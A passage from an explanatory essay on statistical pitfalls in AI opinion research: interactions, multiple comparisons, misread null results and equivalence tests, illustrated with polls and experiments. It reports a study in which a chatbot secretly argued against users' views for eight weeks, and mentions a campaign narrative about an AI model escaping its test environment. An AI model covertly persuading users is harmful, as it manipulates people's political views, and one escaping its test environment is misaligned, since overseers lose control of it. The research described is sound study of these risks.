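The same people therefore estimate the interaction with twice the error. The interaction is also usually smaller than the main effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) assumes that it is half as large. If a treatment has an average effect of 20, for example, it might have an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other, a difference of 10. With half the size and twice the error, the interaction is a quarter as many standard errors from zero as the main effect. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, making up this factor of four takes 16 times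 as many people.

If a study has 80% power for its main effect, its interaction is only 0.7 standard errors from zero and has 10% power. At that power, significant estimates are on average more than three times too large.

The result depends on the assumed effect size. Gelman (2023) set out alternative assumptions in a second post under the same title. They can be applied to a text that raises support for an AI law by 5 percentage points on average, an effect that takes about 3,100 people to detect with 80% power if opinion is evenly split.

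| Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6.25 points | +3.75 points | 2.5 | 50,000 |
| +7.5 | +2.5 | 5 | 12,500 |
| +10 | 0 | 10 | 3,100 |
| +15 | −5 | 20 | 800 |

Gelman's 2018 post said that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample size needed for a main effect, assuming the interaction is half as large. When readers questioned that assumption, he conceded that the figure of 16 holds for one set of assumptions. Schweizer and Köppel think discussion of interactions has suffered because methodologists often assume, sometimes without saying so, that an interaction must be smaller than a main effect. They report estimates by Sommet and colleagues that a typical psychology study needs 256 participants to detect an effect that reverses between groups, 1,024 to detect one that disappears in one group,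 and 5,575 to detect one that weakens in one group. These totals depend on guesses about typical effect sizes, which Sommet's team acknowledged might be too low for interactions.

The critics are right that no single multiplier fits every case. But for a paragraph about AI, the top rows of the table look more realistic than the bottom ones. An argument that persuades some people will usually persuade others a little too, and few advocacy groups can afford 12,500 respondents to test one message.

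### Significant in one group but not in the other

Many studies report interactions, though few have the power to detect them. On the methods blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn attributes this mainly to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant. A researcher who finds no significant effect might, for instance, split the participants by their fathers' ages and test again. Simonsohn's other explanation is that researchers find a significant effect in one group but not in the other, and mistakenly infer from this that the groups differ.

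Suppose an experiment tests a text on 200 Democrats and 200 Republicans, with half of each party reading it. The text raises support by 16 points among Democrats (p = 0.02) and by 8 points among Republicans (p = 0.26). The 8-point difference between these effects has a standard error of 10 points. If the text worked equally well on both parties, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 42% of the time. A press release saying that the text persuades Democrats but not Republicans would therefore go beyond the evidence.

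P-values that are further apart can mislead in the same way. Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. They correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of each estimate, so the two estimates would differ by only about 1.1 of those standard errors (p = 0.28).

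When an effect is identical in two groups, it is often significant in one and not in the other, so it is easy to mistake that pattern for evidence that the groups differ. If a text works equally well on both parties and the test within each party has 50% power, exactly one of the two results will be significant half the time. Even with 80% power in each party, that happens 32% of the time.

*Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis et al., 2011) reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals. Where researchers needed to compare two effects, 78 articles tested the difference correctly and 79 made the error of relying on separate significance tests. The sample is 15 years old and limited to neuroscience, so it is weak evidence of how common the error is in research on AI attitudes, but there is no obvious reason to expect the error to be rarer in campaign polls.

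### Twenty tests and one false alarm

When two groups do not differ, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of producing no significant result. Across 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. That chance is 23% with five tests and 92% with 50.

A poll can easily involve 20 comparisons between groups. Rasmussen Reports (2025) and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked 1,067 likely voters about AI in the spring of 2025 and broke the answers down by gender, age, race, party, ideology, education, income, religion, type of community and 2024 vote. With ten characteristics, two questions are enough for 20 comparisons. These wouldn't be fully independent, because party, ideology and vote overlap heavily, so at the 5% significance level the chance of at least one false alarm would be below the 64%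 for independent tests. But if no group truly differed, the average number of false alarms would still be one.

Groups nearly always differ at least slightly, so exaggerated differences are a bigger problem than reports of differences that don't exist. Whoever writes the press release picks the most striking gap, which can be large through sampling error alone. If opinion were the same in every group, the largest of 20 independent gaps between weighted groups of 150 people would still typically be about 16 percentage points.

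The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each needs p below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This controls false alarms but greatly reduces power. A test for an interaction that has 10% power at the ordinary threshold has about 1% at the corrected one.

Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, reported that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and took this to suggest that the topic was non-partisan. The study covered 16 concerns, and conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. If the 16 tests were independent and the groups agreed on everything, at least one test would still be significant 56% of the time. This difference is believable anyway, because conservatives and liberals disagree about inequality on most subjects.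 The claim that the topic is non-partisan is weaker, because only an equivalence test could show that any overall difference was too small to matter.

### The weakest message "across all demographics"

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk, tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of human extinction. Its abstract calls existential risk "the lowest-performing theme across all demographics".

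The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents came from five online panels. Each answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. They picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, avoids the common problem of people giving everything high marks on rating scales.

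The average respondent saw each message about 3.3 times, so each was shown roughly 3,500 times in all. That is plenty of data to rank the 18 messages across the whole sample. Messaging about jobs ranked first, messaging about children also did well, and messaging about existential risk ranked last.

The abstract's claim about every demographic is much weaker. Trippenbach and colleagues contradict it later in the paper, where they write that existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme "for most groups" and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. They single out at least seven groups, including four age bands, women, people without children and Trump voters. Comparing existential risk with each of the other five themes in seven groups requires 35 comparisons. The text gives no group sizes, margins of error or significance tests, including any test of whether the ranking differed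 between groups.

Roughly one American adult in eight is aged 18 to 24, so the sample probably includes about 130 of them. In a group that small, neighbouring themes can easily swap ranks by chance, so the fourth-place ranking is a poor basis for a youth campaign. The findings that people aged 25 to 34 respond most to messages on inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 to messages on mental health, are weak for the same reason. There is better evidence that existential risk ranks near the bottom for most groups, because chance alone would scatter its rank more widely, although the groups overlap and so are not independent.

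Having only three messages per theme would limit the conclusion even with 100,000 respondents. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often. One badly written message about extinction could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. Learning how a theme performs requires more messages, because adding respondents only makes the estimates for the existing three more precise.

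MaxDiff measures preferences between messages, so some message has to finish last. An extinction message that made 10% of readers sign a petition would finish last if all the others persuaded 12%. The paper's claim that such messages "fail to mobilize" people would require a control group that read no message, and ideally a count of real signatures.

Another firm, Engagious, concluded from much less data that one narrative worked with four different groups. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to register their reactions as they listened. The narrative starts with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then describes an AI model that escaped its test environment, and only then presents AI as a threat to humanity. This could well be good advice, and it fits Seismic's finding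 that concrete harms appeal most. But a focus group usually has around ten members. Even with 30 in each, a percentage would have a margin of error of 18 points, so the test could miss large differences between liberal women and conservative men.

### A 12-point gap with no significant party effect

In April 2025 the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked Americans whether the government should strictly regulate AI, and reported that 58% agreed. According to its *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (2025), the polling company YouGov interviewed 1,081 people, selected 1,000 of them to resemble the adult population, and weighted the results. The margin of error was 3.7 points.

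In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) used a poll to argue that the parties' voters agreed too. In the poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation. The article describes the two groups as "of one mind" and reports that party had no significant impact after controlling for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age.

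The raw 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is probably real. In the July poll from the same series, 41% of respondents were Democrats and 37% were Republicans. If April was similar, the poll included about 410 Democrats and 370 Republicans, and the margin of error on the gap was about 8.2 points after weighting. The interval for the gap would then run from about 4 to 20 points. If the parties agreed, chance would produce a gap of at least 12 points about four times in 1,000.

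Both findings can be right because they answer different questions. This could happen, for example, in a country where everyone is either liberal or conservative and ideology alone determines people's views on AI.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are liberal | 80% | 20% |
| Share who are conservative | 20% | 80% |
| Support for strict regulation among liberals | 70% | 70% |
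| Support for strict regulation among conservatives | 50% | 50% |
| Support for strict regulation overall | 66% | 54% |

A liberal Republican in this country has the same views as a liberal Democrat, so party has no effect after controlling for ideology. The parties still differ by the 12 points the poll found because they have different mixes of liberals and conservatives.

Adding controls also makes the estimate less precise. When party and ideology are correlated, few people hold one without the other, and only those few help separate the two effects. In the imaginary country the correlation is 0.6, which multiplies the standard error of the party effect by 1/√(1 − 0.6²), or 1.25, and raises the margin from 8.2 points to about 10. A remaining party gap of 8 points would therefore count as "no significant impact". Eichen and his co-authors don't give the size of the adjusted gap in the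 article, so a reader can't tell whether it was 1 point or 8.

The right comparison depends on the question. A senator who wants to know what Republican voters think needs the unadjusted 54%, because ideology also affects how those voters vote. A political scientist who wants to know whether party loyalty itself shapes opinion has reason to adjust, but must decide whether to control for ideology. If people take their ideology partly from their party, controlling for it removes some of the effect the analysis is meant to measure.

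"Majorities of both" parties is a separate claim, and the Republican majority is uncertain. With about 370 Republicans in the sample, the 54% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true share could be below half.

Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, which reverses the gap. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI* describes an AI Policy Institute poll in which 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats backed a government review of the most advanced models before release. The questions differ, and "strictly regulated by the government" may put off Republicans who would accept milder rules. More than half of each party chose regulation in all three polls, so the agreement looks solid. The party that favours regulation more changes from poll to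 poll, so a single survey is not enough to show which one does.

### Handling groups without ignoring them

Researchers can avoid most of these errors by naming a few groups, with a reason for each, before they see the data. Schweizer and Köppel argue that an interaction supported by theory or earlier evidence is much more likely to be true than one found by splitting the sample by gender only because the data included it. Even at 10% power, testing interactions with such support can raise the share of significant interactions that are real from about a third to two-thirds. Someone testing messages about AI companions could reasonably predict that parents will react more strongly than other adults. Other breakdowns are still worth publishing if the researchers label them as exploratory.

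Researchers should report the difference between the effects in the groups they do name, with its confidence interval. In the experiment on 400 people, that would mean publishing a difference of 8 points with an interval from −12 to 28. Because that interval includes zero, the result is only weak evidence that the effects differ.

When there are many groups, partial pooling works better than testing each one separately. It treats the groups as related and moves each estimate towards the average of all groups, by more when the group's own data are noisy. In its simplest form:

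pooled estimate = average + w × (group's estimate − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of true effects across groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate. Suppose a text raises support by 5 points on average, τ for age groups is 3 points, and the estimate for the youngest group is 17 points with a standard error of 7. Then w is 9/(9 + 49), or 0.16, and the pooled estimate is about 7 points. If the standard error were 2, w would be 0.69 and the pooled estimate would be about 13 points.

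Partial pooling reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest of 20 gaps, because it moves the noisiest estimates furthest towards the average. However, researchers have to estimate τ, the standard deviation of the true group values, from the observed spread between groups, which is difficult with only four or five groups. The method also pulls a group that really is unusual towards the others.

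Some researchers object that this caution leads people to ignore real differences. Schweizer and Köppel worry that warnings about sample size will drive psychologists away from interactions altogether, although much psychological theory is about them. Gelman himself says that researchers should keep looking for interactions and should not assume they are zero. He wants them to accept a lot of uncertainty and stop trying to reach statistical significance.

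The objection is a good one, because applying the average to every group is also an estimate and can be wrong. In the age-group example, using the average for each group gives a typical error of about 3 points (τ), while using the youngest group's own noisy estimate gives a typical error of 7. The average is therefore the better guess for that group, and partial pooling is slightly better still, at 2.8. For a group large enough to have a standard error of 2, its own estimate is more accurate than the average, and partial pooling reduces the error to about 1.7.

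Reporting only the average effect is most dangerous when a treatment has opposite effects on different groups. A warning label on chatbots might make adults more careful and teenagers more curious, and a study that reported only the average could persuade a legislature to require a label that harms the people it was meant to protect. Such reversals are also the easiest differences in effect to detect. If a text moved one group up by 15 points and another down by 5, an experiment on 800 people would have 80% power to detect the difference between the two effects.

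## Reading a result of no effect

When a text raises one group's scores and lowers another's, the average effect can be near zero even though both groups reacted. But people usually make a simpler mistake about missing effects, which is to cite a null result, meaning one that isn't statistically significant, and say that there is no effect.

After a null result, a researcher can sometimes say only that they detected no effect. With enough data, they may be able to say that any effect is too small to matter. No amount of data can establish that the effect is exactly zero, because a tiny effect would produce almost the same results. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant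 finding misread it as showing no effect.

Suppose an experiment tests whether a paragraph about AI changes support for a licensing law, and the estimate is d = 0.02, or one percentage point if opinion is evenly split. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.30, so the paragraph might have lowered support by as much as 13 points or raised it by as much as 15. With 3,000 people per group, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, or from a 1.5-point drop to a 3.5-point rise. Neither study detected a statistically significant effect, but only the large one shows that any effect is small.

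The p-value doesn't show this difference. It is 0.89 in the small study and 0.44 in the large one, so a reader who takes a high p-value as evidence of no effect would trust the weaker study more.

### How to show that an effect is too small to matter

An equivalence test can support the claim that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect of interest, ideally before seeing any data. Suppose it is d = 0.1, or five percentage points on an evenly split question. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The first tests whether the data rule out a true effect of +0.1 or more, and the second whether they rule out −0.1 or less. If the data rule out both, the researcher can call the effect equivalent to zero for the purpose at hand.

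A shortcut gives the same answer: the effect passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1. This works because a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, which matches the two tests. The table applies the rule to four invented results.

| Estimated d | People per group | 95% interval | 90% interval | Reading if 0.1 is the smallest effect of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
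| 0.02 | 100 | −0.26 to 0.30 | −0.21 to 0.25 | Inconclusive |
| 0.02 | 3,000 | −0.03 to 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.06 | Too small to matter |
| 0.06 | 10,000 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.08 | Not zero, but too small to matter |
| 0.12 | 1,000 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Not zero, and may or may not matter |

Showing equivalence takes slightly more people than detecting an effect of the same size. If the true effect is zero, 80% of estimates fall within 1.28 standard errors of it, and the 90% interval extends another 1.645 on each side. For 80% power, the smallest effect of interest, Δ, must therefore be at least 2.93 standard errors, which gives:

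people per group ≈ 17.1/Δ²

If the true effect is zero, showing that it lies within Δ = 0.1 standard deviations of zero takes about 1,700 people per group, compared with 1,570 to detect an effect of 0.1. If the true effect is 0.05, the estimate tends to fall closer to one of the bounds, and about 4,950 people per group are needed. An experiment with 100 people per group can reliably show equivalence only within 0.41, or about 21 percentage points. Even if its 89 respondents were split evenly between academics and others, the Harvard survey could show only that the two groups agree to within about 0.6 standard deviations.

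Deciding how large an effect must be to matter is harder than the arithmetic. Drug regulators long ago fixed limits in advance for generic medicines. The 90% confidence interval for how much of the drug the body absorbs must lie between 80% and 125% of the amount for the original. Nobody has agreed on such limits for opinions about AI, so a company that wants to report no effect has a reason to choose wide bounds, and a critic has a reason to choose narrow ones.

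### Comparing zero with a rival hypothesis

The Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the data are under two hypotheses, is an alternative that tests zero itself. When a hypothesis allows a range of effects, the calculation averages the probability of the data over that range. One hypothesis here is that the effect is exactly zero. Its rival allows a range of effects, and a common choice is a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s, so that s is roughly the size of effect the researcher would expect if there were one. For an estimate z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is:

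√(1 + s²/SE²) × e^(−(z²/2) × s²/(s² + SE²))

These are the results for the estimate of d = 0.02:

| People per group | Rival expects effects of about 0.1 | Rival expects effects of about 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 3,000 | 3.0 | 14 |

A factor of 1.2 is next to no evidence, and 14 is fairly strong. The table also shows the method's weak point. The small study seems to offer better evidence for no effect when the rival hypothesis expects huge effects (3.6) than the large study does when the rival is realistic (3.0). Anyone who wants to "confirm" a null can do so by comparing it with an implausible alternative. A wide range of expected effects includes many that the data contradict, which lowers the alternative's average fit to the data.

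A large Bayes factor also doesn't prove that the effect is zero. With 3,000 people per group, the data are only about 1.25 times more probable if the true effect is 0.01 than if it is zero, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two. A legislator rarely needs to know whether an effect is exactly zero, so the equivalence test is more useful for most policy questions.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

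Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe often say the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises. The British House of Lords told policymakers not to let apocalyptic concerns distract them, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read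 nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, and how large their impact would be, though not every study asked about all three.

If the critics are right, headlines about existential risk should lower people's ratings of present harms. The table gives the effect on those ratings. The intervals are approximate because they are calculated from the published estimates and uncorrected p-values.

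| Rating of present harms | Study and scale | Change | p | p after correction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Capability | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Likelihood | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Likelihood | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
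| Impact | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
| Impact | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

Hoes and Gilardi support their title with these estimates and p-values, but they report no equivalence test and name no smallest effect of interest. Still, the title is partly right. Distraction would lower people's ratings of present harms, so only the lower end of each interval matters. In Study 3, the 90% intervals for the ten-point scales rule out any fall larger than about 0.15 points, which most people would consider negligible. Hoes and Gilardi had good evidence that the headlines don't make people think present harms less likely, and could have said so with a test designed for the purpose.

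The evidence on impact is weaker. In Study 2 the existential headlines lowered the rating by 0.42 points, as the critics predicted. Hoes and Gilardi call this a trend because the corrected p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold. Pooling the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.06. Chance would produce a disagreement as large as the one between Studies 2 and 3 only about one time in 90, so differences in the samples or the questions may also have contributed. Study 2's participants were half British, and each participant rated one statement per category instead of all of them.

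Correcting for multiple tests, as Hoes and Gilardi did for their 69 preregistered hypotheses, also makes it easier to report that an effect is absent. The correction raises the p-values, which guards against false alarms when researchers claim to have found an effect.

The claim also becomes stronger outside the results section, which reports only a lack of "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the discussion, the claim is that existential narratives do "not reduce concern for immediate harms". The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents the study as the first systematic data showing that awareness of present threats persists despite apocalyptic warnings. Hoes is more careful in the release, saying only that debate about the distant future doesn't automatically make people less alert to today's problems.

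The experiments also can't settle the House of Lords' worry, which was about policymakers. Reading five headlines might not change a person's opinions, but a year of such headlines could still determine how a committee spends its time.

### Two studies that fixed their bounds in advance

On 2 August 2026, a rule in the European Union's AI Act took effect requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. A week earlier, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A third saw no notice, a third a prominent AI label, and a third the label plus the instructions telling the chatbot to change their minds.

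Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. After adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The team had preregistered bounds of ±3.7 points (d = 0.15) and calculated that the test had 89% power if the label had no effect. The interval lies well within those bounds, so the result passes the equivalence test. Telling people about the chatbot's instructions, however, cut the persuasive effect to 6.3 points.

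The equivalence bounds were generous, since a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence would still have counted as equivalent to no label. The interval is more informative than the finding of equivalence, because it rules out a reduction of more than about a sixth. A good explanation for the null result is that between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their result doesn't apply to AI-generated posts in a social media feed, where people may not know who or what wrote them.

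This otherwise careful paper makes one mistake when it reports that anger "did not rise" among people who learned of the chatbot's instructions. The measured increase was a non-significant 0.13 on a seven-point scale, but the interval runs up to 0.27, or about 0.23 standard deviations. That is more than the 0.15 that the same researchers treated as large enough to matter for persuasion.

A study of hiring shows how a single bound can be strict for one question and lax for another. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered safeguards such as an appeal to a human or an independent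 bias audit. If people want safeguards only to correct mistakes, safeguards should matter more to them when mistakes are common.

The team had preregistered that a change of up to 0.05 in the probability of choosing a system, across the whole range of error rates, would be negligible. Changes in the value of an appeal, a bias audit and the option to ask for a human from the start all met this bound. The value of having a human involved in the decision fell from 28.5 percentage points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants to 23.9 points at 30%. That change did not meet the bound and would have needed one of ±0.07.

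An appeal raised the chance that people would choose a system by 15.6 points. Its value passed the test for negligible change across error rates even with a stricter bound of 3 points, about a fifth of that value. This is convincing evidence that the appeal's value hardly depends on the error rate. The bias audit was worth only 6.8 points, so a bound of 5 points would treat a change of almost three-quarters of its value as negligible. Passing the test with that bound is therefore weak evidence that the audit's value doesn't depend on the error rate.

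A well-supported null result can still have several explanations. The researchers favour the view that people partly value fair procedures for their own sake, but they acknowledge that applicants may instead doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many errors.

### Bounds chosen without preregistration

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, grouped three people with a fourth player run by a computer, which they described to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how many of their 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. The researchers had predicted that people would cooperate less with an AI. Among 236 participants, groups told the fourth player was an AI gave 0.40 tokens less on average, with a 90% interval for the difference from −3.75 to 2.95.

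Mutzner and colleagues concluded that the two conditions were equivalent within ±5 tokens. They had preregistered the hypotheses but not the equivalence test or its bounds. They had also planned to set the sample size with a power analysis based on a pilot study, but abandoned that plan when the pilot showed effects close to zero. To their credit, they disclose all of this, but a reader can't know whether they would have chosen ±5 if the interval had reached −6.

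Other reasonable bounds give a different answer. The paper describes 5 tokens as 5% of the endowment, but it is also about 12% of what groups typically gave, and 0.24 standard deviations. With the 0.15 standard deviations used in the chatbot-disclosure study, the bounds would have been about ±3.1 tokens, and the result would have failed the equivalence test. The main analysis also allows for differences between individuals but not between groups, although players in a group saw and responded to one another's total contributions. Allowing for group differences would probably widen the interval, and a standard error a little over a third larger would have been enough to fail the test at ±5 tokens.

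Low statistical power normally makes it harder for researchers to detect an effect. In an equivalence test, it makes it harder for them to conclude that any effect is negligible. This is an advantage because an underpowered study is less likely to be mistaken for evidence of no effect, but only if the researchers set the equivalence bounds before seeing the data. If they choose the bounds afterwards, they can make them wide enough to contain any confidence interval.

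### Whether one percentage point is negligible

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, which used it for eight weeks. One group's version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified version, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

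Secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from roughly zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. When the team treated one question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, secret persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The secret effect is statistically significant on the team's preregistered one-sided test, but it is below a smallest effect of interest of d = 0.1 and would also count as negligible by the bounds in the disclosure and cooperation studies. Those bounds suit questions about whether a label or a description noticeably changes people's behaviour, but a smaller effect can change the result of a vote. One percentage point would move a ballot measure from losing with 49.5% to winning with 50.5%, and Velez and colleagues say that effects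 of this size could matter in a close election.

One point is an overestimate of what a company could do in practice, for several reasons. The team chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of people in the secret condition had heard about basic income from the chatbot, so the team added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. Even then, 40% never heard about it from the chatbot. If only a third of voters used such a chatbot, a one-point effect on its users would move the whole electorate by a third of a point.

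The study may also have underestimated the effect. The instructions limited the chatbot to one brief mention per conversation, and the team didn't train the model to be more persuasive, which a company could do. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content.

Another null result in the paper is weaker evidence than it appears. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings to bring up basic income heard about it more than twice as often as a result, but the team found they were "no more persuaded". If the effect were proportional to exposure, it would be about 0.05 in the third of people with the most openings and 0.02 in the third with the fewest. The standard error within each third is about 0.03, so the experiment had little chance of detecting such a difference. A company that pushed its message harder might still get a larger effect, but it might also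 lose customers, since people in the secret condition were already less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

A one-point effect is negligible to someone who wants to know whether the 20-point shifts in survey experiments happen unnoticed in daily life, and the interval rules out shifts that large here. For someone deciding whether companies should have to let outsiders audit a chatbot's hidden instructions, one point might well be the smallest effect that matters, and the data can't exclude an effect three times that size. Showing that any effect is smaller than one point in either direction would take about 16 times as many respondents, or roughly 40,000.

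Velez and his co-authors had planned to survey people again four weeks later, but cancelled the follow-up because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted. In an earlier test on attitudes to social media, the team found that about 60% of the effect of a guided conversation remained after three weeks.

### Nulls that nobody publishes

Researchers often don't publish null results, even though weak ones can be informative when pooled. Suppose ten teams each test the same text on 100 people per group, and the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations. On average, about one team will get a significant result. If only that team publishes, readers will see an effect of around 0.34. If all ten publish, the pooled data will cover 1,000 people per group and typically give an estimate of 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.19. Nine null results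 and one significant result can therefore be good evidence of a small effect, but an advocate who only counts them will report that nine out of ten studies found nothing.

AI may worsen the shortage of published null results. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the puzzles behind scientists' own papers and asked for hypotheses. Only 0.8% of the papers proposed that an expected effect would be absent, and every model proposed this far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, none of the models did. The team suggests that the models learned this from a literature that already leaves out nulls.

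They also found that, across 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, the share with any null statements fell after ChatGPT was released. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since much else changed in those years. The drop would also matter little if most null statements were misreadings of the kind Murphy and colleagues found.

### How both sides use a weak null

An underpowered study will often find no effect even when there is one. If a chatbot raises loneliness among its users by 0.1 standard deviations, an experiment with 100 people per group will miss it about 89% of the time, and the company can announce that it found no effect. A campaign group can use the same design to claim that a company's parental controls "make no difference" and call for a ban. Neither claim would pass an equivalence test with bounds of −0.1 and +0.1 standard deviations, because the 90% confidence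 interval from 100 people per group is 0.47 wide and can't fit between them.

Both sides of a debate can also cite the same weak null result. When Bohlen's team showed people charts of how a bicycle-forecasting model worked, use of the model rose by a non-significant 4 points. An opponent of transparency laws can say that explanations had no significant effect, and a supporter can say that use went up. Similarly, people who warn about extinction can cite the title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper, and people who think the warnings distract can cite the 0.42-point fall in Study 2.

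Arguments from the absence of evidence outside the laboratory need the same care. Tadepalli (2026), *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a post published a week before the Velez experiment, reviews studies in which AI out-persuades expert humans and asks whether this carries over to the real world. Tadepalli answers "no" and writes in a later heading that there is "no evidence" of AI persuasion in the wild. How much that absence proves depends on how visible the effect would be. If chatbots were moving voters by 20 points, pollsters would have noticed. A one-point shift would fall within the margin of error of any ordinary poll, and Velez's team could barely detect one in a controlled experiment on 2,566 people. Tadepalli's argument is therefore strong against mass persuasion but has almost no bearing on small effects.

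Sound null results can also be misused. A lobbyist could cite the disclosure experiment as proof that AI labels don't work, but it tested one kind of label on people who already knew they were talking to a machine. A campaigner could cite it to demand that chatbots reveal their instructions. The experiment supports that demand much better, but in real use people could ignore the chatbot altogether, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the notice may lose its effect once people have seen it many times.

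## How strong the evidence must be before governments act on it

A reader who has checked a study's sample, wording and statistical power can estimate how likely its claim is to be true. A government must also decide how likely the claim has to be before acting on it. AI policy researchers disagree about this threshold, though less than the tone of their exchanges suggests.

### Bommasani and Casper on evidence-based policy

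In the journal *Science* in July 2025, Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, and 19 co-authors argued that AI policy should rest on credible evidence and generate more of it. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview with his own institute, Bommasani says the first difficulty is deciding what counts as credible, since health policy may rely on randomised trials while economic policy often accepts forecasts. The second, he says, is getting anyone to produce good evidence. His team wants companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks, let outsiders test models before release and publish the test conditions, and protect researchers who test models in good faith from legal threats. The *Science* article also recommends agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which response, so that people who expect different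 findings can still agree on what to do.

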